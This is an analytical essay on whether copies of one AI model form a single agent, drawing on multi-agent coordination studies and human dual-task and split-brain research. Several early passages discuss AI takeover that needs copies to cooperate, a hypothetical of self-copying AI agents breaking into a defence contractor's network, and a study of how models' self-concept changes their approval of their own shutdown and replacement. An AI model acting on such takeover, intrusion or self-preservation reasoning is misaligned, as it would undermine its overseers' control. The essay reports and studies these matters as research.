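Since 2025, writers have disagreed about whether copies of one AI model already form a single agent. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) makes a case that they share a mind. In this view, a mind is a stable character that the model's weights sustain, such as the helpful assistant that chatbot users meet, so every server running the model can host the same mind at once. The difficulty is that instances with the same character can hold contradictory beliefs because their contexts differ.

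A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values?* more or less assumes that an AI's copies would be unified. The commenter predicts that a highly capable AI with more chips will make more copies of itself to pursue more resources, and compares them to a growing horde of zombies. The software engineer Sean Goedecke draws the opposite conclusion from Anthropic head Dario Amodei's description of a million AI instances as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Goedecke argues that a country has many centres of power, so it is nothing like a single perfect mind.

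*AI identity is not tied to its model* (2026) also expects something like a civilisation. The post draws on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where one agent had moved from a Claude model to Kimi K2.5, another company's model, and described this as waking up in a different body. It therefore apparently identified with its memories rather than its weights. Another agent spent nearly all its time spreading hadith, the recorded sayings of Muhammad. If context shapes goals this strongly, copies of one model will have different goals, and a sudden takeover that needs all of them to cooperate becomes less likely.

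A commenter called this almost completely false, arguing that training sets a model's values and context only changes which actions serve them. A model trained to be helpful will discuss hadith if the conversation seems to call for it, so the hadith agent fits both explanations. The commenter offered another case that could distinguish them. After a long conversation full of antisemitic material, Claude Opus still refused to help design an AI that would kill people of certain races, although agreeing would have been the natural continuation. The post's author replied that copies could share these limits and still support different religions, and that this is enough to bring them into conflict.

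The reply is persuasive about unity of action. Two lawyers with the same training and ethics will argue hard for opposite sides if opposing clients hire them. Shared values rule out some plans for every copy but leave many others, and the copies still have to settle on one.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, found that modest training can change whether a model identifies its copies as itself. They trained versions of five open-weight models on 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs, each version with a different account of what "I" refers to. The pairs expressed no preferences or intentions. Before training, fewer than 1 percent of the models' answers identified an identical copy as "me". The figure rose to 70 percent for versions trained to identify with their weights and 80 percent for those trained to identify with their goal, but was zero for those trained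 to identify with one running process.

Hao and Ho then asked the models to approve a proposal to shut them down and give their work to an identical copy. The original models approved in 47 percent of cases, the weights versions in 74 percent and the goal versions in 95 percent. When the replacement was an unrelated system, the weights versions approved in only 18 percent. Training could therefore make instances more willing to give way to one another, which a team needs when its members must settle on one plan. But the models were answering questions about imagined situations, and agreeing to be replaced is different from dropping a plan halfway through a job.

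The original models also approved replacement by an unrelated system in 58 percent of cases, more often than they approved replacement by their own copy. They evidently did not need to regard a system as themselves to let it take over. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI can coherently identify itself as the instance, the model or the character. This choice affects whether the instances act as one agent only if it changes what they do.

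In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) treat the question as a practical legal one. They imagine a Claude agent that creates 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. One or more of the AI systems involved then breaks into a defence contractor's network, and they ask whether the Claudes are one agent or 18. They think that counting models, instances or conversations cannot settle this, because copies may share goals, compete, or do some of both.

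They propose that the law create a unit, a corporation that is run by AI systems and owns money and computing power. An action would count as the corporation's only if it carried a secure digital certificate. The AI managers would have good reason to give broad powers only to systems that shared their goals, since others could waste or steal the assets. Corporations that chose badly would tend to run out of money, so over time those that remained would act like coherent agents, whatever their members thought about identity. This is an argument for organisation, because the certificate controls which actions take effect, much as the basal ganglia do for movement. However, the certificate only controls actions that need the corporation's authority, so a copy could still break into a network without one.

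### From one body to many copies

Because copies do not share a body, they need to select one option only when they share an output or resource, such as a single final report or a sum of money that can be spent once. Anthropic set up a team of this kind to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. It gave 45 agents the same prompt, separate virtual machines and a shared forum. The agents worked in parallel and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which submissions were new and valid.

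The parts of a body also share its fate, because a hand cannot leave and gains nothing if the stomach starves. An operator, however, can shut down one copy of an AI and keep the rest, or have each work for a different employer, so any common interest between copies has to come from their training or instructions.

On the other hand, copies can sometimes agree without communicating. If two instances have the same weights, context and random settings, they will make the same choice. Even when their contexts differ slightly, each can usually predict the other's choice by working out what it would do in the other's position. This helps when all the copies should do the same thing, such as refuse a certain kind of request, but causes problems when they should do different things. Identical copies offered a list of jobs, for example, may all pick the first one. They can avoid this if each copy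 has its own number and takes the job with that number, which requires only 14 bits per copy for 10,000 copies.

As the copies work, their contexts diverge and they become harder to predict. Flint et al. (2026) point out in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction makes a group's behaviour harder to predict than a single model's. A developer who has thoroughly tested one copy may therefore still fail to predict how a thousand will behave together.

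A broadcast plan unites only the copies that adopt it. If each copy independently has a 99 percent chance of adopting it, the chance that all 100 copies in a team do so is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. In a team of 10,000, about 100 copies will be doing something else. This may matter little if each copy is writing a separate report, but a single copy could delete a database they all share.

### What serial steps cost

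A selecting stage also takes time. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the greatest possible speedup when only part of a job can run in parallel:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here n is the number of processors or instances, and p is the share of the work they can do in parallel. If 5 percent of the work is serial, p is 0.95. A hundred instances then finish the job at most 16.8 times faster than one, and 10,000 instances at most 19.96 times faster. The speedup cannot exceed 20 times, however many instances are added.

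*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) accounts for coordination by replacing n with nE, where E is the team's efficiency and is less than 1. With ten instances and an efficiency of 0.5, the speedup drops from 6.9 to 4.2. With 10,000, it drops only from 19.96 to 19.92, because by then the serial work takes up nearly all the time. But the formula treats efficiency as fixed, so it predicts that another instance always helps a little. In practice, coordination can get harder as a team grows.

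In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five copies of the same model, giving each team 20 small programming tasks. Teams sped up most when the tasks were largely independent and hardly at all when most tasks depended on earlier ones. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median speedup was 1.36. When the copies chose their own tasks and discussed them, it was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single copy. These self-organising teams also had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks. Their members overwrote one another's files and started tasks before the work they depended on was ready.

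The self-organising teams had these conflicts even though they exchanged more messages. This supports the view that organisation matters more than the amount of communication, but not conclusively, since the teams may have sent more messages because they had more to sort out. However, copies with fixed assignments spent longer waiting for the slowest member of the team.

Teams can also lose time when agents share too little information. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams are often slower than one agent because the workers have to rediscover what the orchestrator already knows, such as earlier decisions, which a single agent has in its context. The paper's system splits up a stage of the work only when it expects this to save more time than the workers will spend on rediscovery and on making their results fit together. It finished tasks 2.6 times faster on average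 than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A wider channel might reduce the rediscovery, which gives the bandwidth view some support.

Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) mentions the usual counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which applies when a larger team takes on more work in the same time. If serial steps take 5 percent of each day and all 10,000 instances are busy for the rest, the team does about 9,500 times as much work as one instance. A serial stage therefore severely limits a team trying to prove one theorem quickly, if each step depends on the last, but only slightly limits a team answering millions of separate questions.

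Developers can reduce the serial share by broadcasting less often, but each instance then acts alone for longer. At 50 tokens a second and one broadcast every ten minutes, an instance writes 30,000 tokens between broadcasts. If the plan becomes outdated just after a broadcast, nearly all of those tokens may be wasted. For a team of 10,000 instances, that would be nearly 300 million tokens.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose that every instance waits while the selecting stage chooses a plan, which takes c seconds, and that this happens every T seconds. Suppose also that the plan becomes outdated λ times a second on average, and that all work on an outdated plan is wasted. A change waits T/2 seconds on average for the next broadcast, so the share of time lost is roughly

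c/T + λT/2

This is smallest when T = √(2c/λ). If choosing a plan takes 30 seconds and plans last an hour on average, the best interval is just under eight minutes and the team loses 13 percent of its time. If plans last only ten minutes on average, the best interval is about three minutes and the loss is 32 percent. A team can lose less by letting instances keep working while it chooses a plan, or by interrupting only the instances that a change affects. Still, a central stage suits work in which plans last much longer than they take to choose.

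### What the two views predict

The bandwidth view and the organisation view predict different rates of conflicting actions among instances when an experimenter changes one feature of a team.

| Change to the team | Bandwidth view | Organisation view |
|---|---|---|
| Replace text with a latent channel, with the same rules for choosing a plan | Conflicts fall | Conflicts stay about the same, though answers may improve |
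| Narrow the link until it carries little more than the plan | Conflicts rise | Conflicts stay low |
| Remove the selecting stage and leave every link open | Conflicts stay low | Conflicts rise |
| Make plans go out of date faster than the stage can replace them | Conflicts stay low if the link is wide | Conflicts rise |

The views also differ on how much bandwidth is enough. If Sotala and Valpola's comparison with the corpus callosum is a good guide, widening a link should do little until it approaches the scale of the connections inside each mind. In the organisation view, most of the benefit should come at much lower bandwidth, once the link can carry a plan and the facts needed to choose it.

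The organisation view predicts that when a person does two tasks at once, the tasks will have to queue at the stage that selects a response, even though the brain regions involved are densely connected. The bandwidth view gives no particular reason to expect a queue. If there is one, it should get shorter when those regions exchange information faster, wherever in the process the delay occurs.

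## Dual-task experiments and brain recordings in people

When people have to respond to two stimuli in quick succession, the second response is usually delayed. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. It occurs even when the two tasks use different senses and different hands, so competition for the same sense or hand cannot explain it. If the organisation view is right about people, the delay should arise at response selection, the step where a person chooses which action to make in response to a stimulus.

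### One trial in milliseconds

In *Parsing a Cognitive Task* (2005), Sigman and Dehaene tested 32 people on two easy tasks. A number between 21 and 69 flashed on a screen, and they pressed a key with the right hand to show whether it was larger or smaller than 45. They also heard a tone and pressed a key with the left hand to show whether it was high or low. Half the people did the tone task first and half did the number task first, with a gap of up to 1,025 milliseconds between the stimuli.

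In Sigman and Dehaene's model, each task has three stages: perception, decision and movement. Perception and movement can overlap with any stage of the other task, but only one decision can run at a time. For the easiest version of the number task, they estimated that perception and movement together took 180 milliseconds and the decision took 550.

Suppose, for simplicity, that both tasks take these times, and that perception takes 120 of the 180 milliseconds and movement takes the other 60. A person doing either task alone then responds 730 milliseconds after the stimulus. If the second stimulus appears 100 milliseconds after the first, the trial runs as follows, with times in milliseconds from the first stimulus.

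| Stage | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0–120 | 100–220 |
| Waiting | none | 220–670 |
| Decision | 120–670 | 670–1,220 |
| Movement | 670–730 | 1,220–1,280 |

The second response comes 1,180 milliseconds after its own stimulus, 450 milliseconds slower than usual. With a gap of 300 milliseconds between the stimuli, it would still come 1,280 milliseconds after the first stimulus, because the second decision cannot start until 670 milliseconds after that stimulus. The second response time would therefore fall to 980 milliseconds. Once the gap reaches 550 milliseconds, the second decision no longer has to wait.

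### Which stage has to wait

The delay alone does not show which stage is responsible, so Sigman and Dehaene made the number task harder in three ways. Spelling the number as a word made it slower to perceive, choosing a number close to 45 made it slower to compare, and asking for two taps on the key made the response slower to carry out.

In the trial above, the model predicts that an extra 70 milliseconds spent perceiving the second stimulus would not delay the second response, because the person would otherwise have spent that time waiting. Extra time on the second decision would always delay the second response. Extra time on the first decision would delay both responses, but extra time on the first movement would delay only the first, because the second decision can begin while the first hand is still moving.

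The results fit these predictions. The table gives the slowing in milliseconds, with "none" where there was no statistically significant difference.

| Change to the number task | Number first: number response | Number first: tone response, short gap | Number second: number response, short gap | Number second: number response, long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelled out as a word | 74 | 87 | none | 68 |
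| Close to 45 | 91 | 100 | 86 | 92 |
| Two taps | 175 | none | 255 | 215 |

People could evidently read the word while the tone task was still delaying their decision about the number. They could also decide about the tone while making the second tap. Only the comparison with 45 both delayed the tone task and was delayed by it.

Another ten people did the number task alone. The second tap slowed them by 249 milliseconds on average but hardly changed how much their response times varied. Closeness to 45 slowed them by 41 milliseconds but made their response times more variable. Sigman and Dehaene conclude that the brain decides by accumulating noisy evidence up to a threshold, and that this accumulation is the stage that has to wait.

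In 2006, Sigman and Dehaene varied the order of the stimuli unpredictably and let people choose which task to answer first. The choice depended largely on which stimulus people finished perceiving first. Spelling out the number made people more likely to start with the tone, which could come about 38 milliseconds later than otherwise and still have an even chance of being answered first. Making the number comparison harder had no such effect. People also had a bias towards the number, but the queue was mostly first come, first served, which keeps decisions apart efficiently but is a poor way to choose the best plan.

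### Delayed or missed altogether

A stimulus that has to wait may also disappear from awareness. In the attentional blink, people looking for two targets in a rapid stream of images often miss the second if it comes within about half a second of the first. Marti, Sigman and Dehaene (2012), in *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period*, produced both the delay and the blink with the same stimuli. People first responded to a high or low tone, then to a Y or a Z in a stream of other letters that changed every 100 milliseconds. On some trials they responded late to the letter, and on others not at all. They missed the letter more often when they had responded slowly to the tone.

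Marti and colleagues recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The letter evoked much the same activity in visual areas about 270 and 350 milliseconds after it appeared, whether people responded late or missed it. Two later waves of activity, which included parietal and frontal cortex, were delayed when people responded late and sharply reduced when they missed the letter. This fits the router model, in which a stimulus waits in a sensory store and fades if the wait is too long. But the recordings come from only ten people, partly because Marti and colleagues left out six who rarely missed the letter.

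The attentional blink may also have more than one cause. *Research snap-shot*, a forum post about global workspace theory, notes that people can often detect three targets in a row, and that they do better when they try to remember the whole sequence than when they look for particular items. A fixed period of blindness after each target would not produce either result. *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* also argues against treating the blink as a single phenomenon.

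### Watching the queue form

Yue, Newton and Marois (2025), in *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, looked for the queue in 26 people, using a scanner that measured blood flow across the brain every 199 milliseconds, about ten times as often as usual. In one task, people heard one of eight sounds and moved their eyes to the matching place on a screen. In the other, they saw one of eight colours and pressed a key with the matching finger. Having eight options slowed each response to about a second. The second response took 1,607 milliseconds when the gap between the stimuli was 300 milliseconds, and 1,072 milliseconds when the gap was 1,500.

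Yue and colleagues trained software to recognise from brain activity which of the eight sounds or colours someone was responding to. They used it to track when information about each task appeared while people did both. In the auditory cortex, information about the sound appeared on time even when the sound came second. The multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that are active in many demanding tasks, processed the tasks in turn. At the short gap, information about the first task appeared there on time, but information about the second peaked 697 milliseconds later than when people did that task alone. In people whose second responses were more delayed, information about the second task also tended to appear later in this network, although it did not peak later.

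The part of the motor cortex that controls the hands also seemed to help choose the response. When people were slow, its activity peaked later but did not start later. If it had only carried out a decision made elsewhere, its activity would have started later too. This partly supports Cisek's view that the brain chooses between actions in the same regions that guide them. A system can therefore have a serial stage without making all its decisions in one place.

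The evidence that perception runs in parallel is less complete. In the scanner study it comes only from hearing, because the visual cortex responded strongly to both tasks. Other experiments suggest that some of the interference starts before response selection. In Duncan, Roberge and colleagues (2020), *Dual task interference on early perceptual processing*, people identified a first target and then said which side of a briefly shown square had a gap in it. They were less accurate when the square closely followed the first target, even when they did not have to shift attention to another place or switch senses, tasks or hands.

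Understanding a word may also be delayed. *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes* describes an experiment by Lien and colleagues in which a word followed a tone. When the gap between them was short, the brain's response to the word's meaning was weaker and came later. Perception seems to slow down or lose detail when the central stage is busy, though it does not stop.

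### Sharing, strategy and practice

The delay could also arise if both decisions ran at once and shared a limited capacity. Suppose that in the trial above, the first decision keeps 70 percent of the capacity once the second stimulus is ready, and the second decision gets 30 percent. The first decision then ends at 863 milliseconds instead of 670. By that time the second is partly finished, so it ends at 1,220 milliseconds, the same as in a queue. Only the first response can therefore distinguish the two accounts, because sharing would make it 193 milliseconds slower.

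In the 2005 experiment, the length of the gap did not affect the first response, and in the scanner study the short gap slowed it by only 32 milliseconds. Both results favour a queue, or sharing in which the first task gets nearly all the capacity. In the 2006 experiment, when people could not predict the order of the tasks, the response to a tone that came first did slow, from 964 to 1,142 milliseconds. However, each millisecond cut from the gap then added 1.3 milliseconds to the response time for the number that followed, while both a queue and simple sharing predict an increase of one millisecond. Sigman and Dehaene attribute the excess to the time it takes to set up one task and drop it for the next.

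People can also alternate between two decisions before finishing either. Kang, Löffler and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple decisions about one object involve parallel sensory acquisition*, showed people a patch of moving blue and yellow dots and asked them to judge which colour was more common and whether the dots were mostly moving left or right. People reported both answers with a single eye or hand movement to one of four targets, one for each combination. Response time would depend on the slower decision if the two ran in parallel, and on the sum of both decision times if they ran in series. The serial account fitted better for 9 of 11 people.

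The researchers then showed the dots for only 120 milliseconds. They expected people to be less accurate when judging both colour and motion than when judging only one, but accuracy did not fall. The brain must have taken in both kinds of evidence at once and stored at least one kind until it could use it. In another version, people reported the two answers with different hands, and their response times suggested that the brain switched between the decisions before completing either, so a serial stage does not have to finish one task before starting another.

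David Meyer and David Kieras proposed in the 1990s that the queue is a strategy, and that people can select two responses at once but hold back the second because the instructions give priority to the first. Yue and colleagues reject this, citing experiments in which people still queued when working in parallel was more efficient and would have earned them money.

Some control over the order is still likely. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* (Szameitat, Vanloo and Müller, 2016) compared two pairs of tasks. One pair required choices, such as whether a face was male or female. The other only required people to press one key when they heard anything and another when they saw a face. People were slower to make the second response in both pairs, so starting two movements can cause a delay even when there is nothing to choose. Doing two tasks together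 activated the lateral prefrontal cortex more than doing them separately. Szameitat and colleagues think this region schedules the tasks. Yue and colleagues, however, found no frontal or parietal area that was active specifically when people did two tasks together.

Practice can make the delay negligible, at least for some pairs of tasks. The tasks may no longer go through the central stage, or they may go through it faster. If practice cut each decision in the worked trial from 550 to 100 milliseconds, the first decision would end at 220 milliseconds, just as the second stimulus was ready for its own. The delay would disappear even though the brain could still handle only one decision at a time. To detect the queue, an experimenter would have to present both stimuli at once, which would make the second response 100 milliseconds late.

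### Ten bits a second

A queue limits how much a person can get done. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second. For example, a fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second if a word has five characters. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Typists slow down greatly when copying random characters, so they evidently rely on this predictability.

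The typist's fingers do not seem to set the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. Other estimates range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. By comparison, the light-sensitive cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

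Zheng and Meister point out that people can make out very little a few degrees from the centre of gaze, though many feel that they take in a whole scene in rich detail at a glance. They also consider the objection that the brain absorbs far more without awareness, and answer it with the example of kittens that grew up seeing only vertical stripes. The kittens' visual system had to learn only that most orientations were missing, which Zheng and Meister calculate amounts to about two bits.

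This second answer covers what the brain learns from its surroundings but not how it controls the body. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. Pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing, because the text stays the same. Someone walking over rough ground constantly adjusts many muscles, and a measure that counted these adjustments could give a much higher figure. The figure of 10 bits per second describes how fast people make deliberate choices, rather than everything the nervous system does.

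They also don't describe the bandwidth of the connections inside the brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person. The number task needs only one bit, larger or smaller, yet it occupied the central stage for about half a second. Numbers close to 45 occupied it for longer, although the answer was still one bit. So a shortage of bandwidth probably doesn't cause the queue, which is evidence against the view that more connection would remove the need to take turns.

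### Recordings that test the workspace

Dual-task experiments show that one decision waits for another, but they don't show that the brain broadcasts anything. Researchers have looked for the broadcast by comparing brain activity when people see a stimulus with activity when they miss the same kind of stimulus. The neuronal workspace model predicts ignition, a sudden spread of activity once a piece of information wins the competition for access to the workspace.

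In 2007 Antoine Del Cul, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene flashed a digit and followed it with a mask at varying intervals. People rarely saw the digit when the interval was below about 50 milliseconds, and usually saw it when the interval was longer. Much visual processing took place in both cases. From about 270 milliseconds after the digit, activity across frontal, parietal and temporal regions followed the same abrupt threshold as people's reports. The late waves in the attentional blink experiment followed a similar pattern.

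Such activity could also reflect people preparing to report what they have seen. Michael Pitts and colleagues tested this in 2014 with shapes that people saw clearly but did not need to report. The P3, a late brain wave that researchers often treat as a sign of ignition, largely disappeared. Part of the apparent broadcast may therefore come from using the information rather than becoming conscious of it.

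The largest direct test came from the Cogitate Consortium, published in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of global workspace theory and of integrated information theory agreed on predictions in advance, and other researchers carried out the experiment. They recorded the brains of 256 people: 120 with functional MRI, 102 with magnetic recordings and 34 with electrodes already implanted for medical reasons. The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

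Workspace theorists predicted that frontal cortex would ignite when an image appeared and again when it disappeared, because both events change what a person is conscious of. The researchers found activity at the start but generally no second ignition at the end. They could also tell from frontal activity what category an image belonged to, such as a face or an object, but not which way a face was turned, although participants could see this clearly.

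Integrated information theory predicted that regions at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible. The researchers did not find this, but they did find activity in visual areas that lasted as long as the image, as the theory also predicted. They also found brief synchronisation between frontal and early visual areas, which fits the workspace theory better.

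Workspace theorists replied that people may not have noticed the image's disappearance as a separate event, because the task didn't depend on it. They also objected that the experiment could not compare conscious with unconscious processing, because everyone saw every image. Supporters of integrated information theory suggested that the electrodes covered too little of the relevant cortex to detect the synchronisation. These explanations are possible, but both sides had accepted the test before seeing the results.

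The missing ignition at the end is a serious problem for the theory's account of when broadcasts occur. The missing detail does less damage to the idea of a narrow workspace, because such a workspace might hold only the fact that a face is present and leave its exact appearance to visual areas. Participants mostly looked at one image at a time, so the experiment could not show whether a broadcast helps a person follow a single plan.

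### Is the queue the workspace?

Marti and colleagues think that the stage that delays responses also gives access to consciousness. Their main evidence is that the late waves of activity were delayed when the response was late and nearly absent when people missed the letter. Similar delays in memory tasks and mental rotation also support their view. These delays occur even when one of the tasks needs no immediate movement, so the tasks seem to be queuing for more than access to the muscles.

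People's judgements of their speed suggest the same thing. According to *Temporal attention causes systematic biases in visual confidence*, people who estimate their response times do not notice the delay to the second response. Perhaps they become aware of the second stimulus only after the first decision is over, since they might be expected to notice the delay if they became aware of the stimulus immediately. But judging one's own speed is also a task, and it too may have to wait until the first decision is over.

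The moving-dot results are harder to reconcile with a single stage. A viewer presumably sees the dots' colour and motion together, yet the brain decides about them one at a time. If so, both features can be in awareness while one decision waits for the other.

*Research snap-shot* gives two reasons for no longer identifying the workspace with the bottleneck for action. The earlier assumption was that practised actions bypass the workspace, which steps in only when parts of the brain try to move the body in conflicting ways. A study of training raised doubts about this because it suggested that practice speeds up processing at the bottleneck rather than sending it by another route. The second reason is that if other systems can move the body without the workspace, a broadcast cannot make them stop while a conflict is being resolved.

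This led the writer to suspect for a time that all motor commands must pass through the workspace. One commenter objected that when someone standing still tips slightly, the ankles correct it without a broadcast. Another suggested that the basal ganglia choose between competing actions, and that the workspace only strengthens some of the signals they receive. The writer found this more convincing. In this account, the workspace can look like a bottleneck for action because it strengthens one signal at a time, and that signal usually wins.

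This division of labour fits the evidence better than a single stage does. It explains how broadcasting and action selection can usually occur together but sometimes separately, as when a masked number activates a participant's motor cortex without being consciously seen. But the scanner study did not find that the basal ganglia processed the two tasks in turn, so the basal ganglia may select actions without causing the tasks to queue.

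### Queuing without conflict

Making decisions one at a time does not by itself prevent contradictory actions. In dual-task experiments, people make both responses, and the first decision delays the second but does not cancel it. To act in a unified way, the brain would also have to reject one response when the two conflict.

In most of these experiments, the brain makes the two decisions one after the other even though they don't conflict. Pressing a left-hand key for a tone does not interfere with pressing a right-hand key for a number, and in the experiment with the moving dots, both decisions even lead to the same movement. The brain may do this as a general precaution against conflict or as a side effect of sharing representations between tasks.

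People do not seem to become less unified when practice removes the delay, as they should if queuing were what unified their behaviour. An experienced driver can talk while steering, and both activities still serve one person's purposes. This is weak evidence, because the queue may still exist but move faster, and the driver may still choose larger goals, such as where to go, one at a time. Researchers cannot switch off the queue in a healthy brain, but surgery on the corpus callosum allows a related test. Patients still show a delay between the two hands after losing most of the direct connection between the hemispheres.

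## Split-brain patients and other cases of cut or thin connections

A callosotomy, a last-resort operation for severe epilepsy, cuts the corpus callosum and removes most of the direct connection between the two halves of the brain. Both halves still control the same body. If a selecting stage makes a person act as one agent, these patients should still act as one, provided the stage survives the operation. It might, because the surgeon doesn't cut the deeper parts of the brain, such as the thalamus and the brainstem.

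Researchers can test one hemisphere at a time because each controls the opposite hand and receives the opposite half of the visual field. Reuter-Lorenz and Miller describe the usual method in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Laterality*. The patient looks at the middle of a screen while a word or picture appears to one side, too briefly for the eyes to move there. If it appears on the left, only the right hemisphere receives it. Speech normally comes from the left hemisphere, so the patient cannot say what appeared but can point to it with the left hand.

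In an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter's *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, a patient is shown the word KEY on the left and RING on the right. The patient reports seeing "ring" and points to a picture of a ring with the right hand, but to a key with the left. Neither hand chooses the picture of a keyring. Each hemisphere has evidently read its own word, and nothing has combined the two words.

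### Two tasks for two hemispheres

Healthy people show a delay when two tasks follow each other closely. If that delay depends on the fibres that the surgeon cut, it should disappear in split-brain patients. An early experiment by Michael Gazzaniga and Roger Sperry suggested that the delay does disappear. They reported in 1966 that these patients could make two choices, one with each hemisphere, as fast as one.

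Pashler and colleagues (1994), in *Sequential operation of disconnected cerebral hemispheres in split-brain patients*, found the opposite. Four patients saw a flash in one half of the visual field and then another in the other half, and made a choice about each flash with the hand on the same side. All four showed a delay very similar to that of healthy people. Pashler and colleagues concluded that structures below the cortex, which the surgery had left intact, must help order the selection of responses.

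*Splitting of the P3 component during dual-task processing* (Hesselmann, Naccache and colleagues, 2012) reviews the attempts to explain this result. In 1998, Richard Ivry and colleagues retested J.W., one of the four patients, and found the delay again. Healthy people slowed down when the two hands had to follow opposite rules for matching stimuli to keys, which suggests that both rules passed through the same stage. Opposite rules hardly affected J.W., so Ivry and colleagues thought that J.W.'s hemispheres selected their responses separately. They thought the delay arose later, when the responses had to start, or from a strategy for following the instructions.

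Eliot Hazeltine and colleagues tested the second possibility in 2008 with J.W. and another of the four, V.P. They presented both stimuli together and asked only for fast responses. The slowdown from doing two tasks became much smaller or disappeared. In the usual experiment, patients may think they have to respond in the order the stimuli appear. That is hard when information about which stimulus came first does not pass easily between the hemispheres, so patients may slow down to avoid responding in the wrong order. This would explain much of the disagreement, since the 1966 experiment also used simultaneous choices.

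Hesselmann and colleagues looked for the serial bottleneck in a patient known as AC, a 36-year-old accountant. About 14 years earlier, a haemorrhage and the surgery to treat it had severed the back half of AC's corpus callosum. AC and 14 healthy people saw two digits 100, 300 or 800 milliseconds apart, one on each side of the screen. For each digit, they pressed a key with the hand on that side to show whether it was larger or smaller than five.

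When the gap shrank from 800 to 100 milliseconds, AC's second response slowed by about half a second, as it would in an ordinary queue. But the first response also slowed, by about 200 milliseconds, and a strict queue would not delay the first task. The table shows how many milliseconds each response slowed per millisecond cut from the gap, comparing the 300 and 100 millisecond conditions. In a strict queue, these values would be 1 for the second response and 0 for the first.

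| Response | AC, left digit first | AC, right digit first | Healthy people, left digit first | Healthy people, right digit first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1.56 | 1.41 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| First | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

AC's brain recordings differed more from those of healthy people. In healthy people, a digit on either side produced the same broad P3, the late wave linked to ignition. In AC, each digit produced its own P3 over the opposite hemisphere, and the two patterns became similar only about 600 milliseconds after the digit. The P3 for the second digit is normally delayed when the tasks are close together in time. In AC it was hardly delayed, although the keypress was.

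Hesselmann and colleagues conclude that the two halves of what is normally one global workspace were largely disconnected in AC. AC's hemispheres seem to have made decisions in parallel and produced the keypresses one after the other. If so, the queue in AC forms after the workspace, close to the movement. The evidence is thin, however. It comes from one patient, whose front callosal fibres were intact, and the P3 for digits on the left was weak. The P3 may also reflect use of a stimulus rather than awareness of it, as Pitts's experiment with unreported shapes showed.

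The results therefore leave three accounts of the serial stage. Pashler and colleagues propose that one selector below the cortex serves both hemispheres. Ivry and colleagues propose that each hemisphere selects its own response and only the start of the movement is serial. Hazeltine and colleagues suggest that the patients may have no fixed serial stage for these tasks, only a cautious way of following instructions. The last two accounts fit the later experiments better, and both imply that the normal bottleneck in response selection depends on connections across the cortex. The organisation view needs to accept that the connections that let the two hemispheres share information also seem to keep them from selecting responses at the same time.

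### Drawing two shapes at once

A drawing task shows this more directly. When most people try to draw a circle with one hand and a square with the other, each shape distorts the other. Elizabeth Franz and colleagues showed a different shape to each hemisphere of split-brain patients, who copied both at once. According to *The Allocation of Attention to Learning of Goal-Directed Actions*, the patients' drawings did not interfere with each other, while healthy people's did, and healthy people also took much longer to start when the shapes differed. Reuter-Lorenz and Miller report that the patients were faster and more accurate than healthy people.

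Here the loss of connection improved performance. This supports the argument by Feng, Musslick and their colleagues that tasks interfere when they share representations, because an intact callosum lets the plan for one hand affect the plan for the other. It also counts against a single selector below the cortex that all responses must pass through. But copying a shape requires very little selection, since the shape itself shows the hand where to go, whereas pressing a particular key for a high or low flash requires following an arbitrary rule. Starting two drawings together may also count as one act, with one signal releasing both hands.

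Neither hand had to give way to the other in this experiment, because the drawings were on separate parts of the page and the experimenter wanted both. A patient who can draw two shapes at once has hands that are somewhat more independent, but has not necessarily lost unity of action. Testing that unity requires a situation in which the hemispheres have incompatible goals.

### When the hands disagree

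Split-brain patients' hands sometimes work against each other, especially soon after surgery. Reuter-Lorenz and Miller mention a patient who put groceries into a cart with one hand and returned them to the shelf with the other. In *Cortical and Subcortical Interhemispheric Interactions Following Partial and Complete Callosotomy*, Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga describe "alien hand" syndrome, in which the left hand seems to obey someone else. These conflicts become rarer as patients recover, and most patients then manage daily life well. But their hemispheres still fail to share words, pictures and touch, which special tests can reveal years later.

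So patients regain much of their unity of action without regaining the lost exchange of information. Reuter-Lorenz and Miller attribute this to the ability of either hemisphere to block the other's responses, which lets the one better suited to a task take control. Experiments with simple flashes point to a similar mechanism. People respond faster to two flashes, one on each side, than to a single flash. Split-brain patients' hemispheres are less able to combine the flashes, yet *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy*, a meta-analysis, reports that studies have repeatedly found a larger benefit in these patients.

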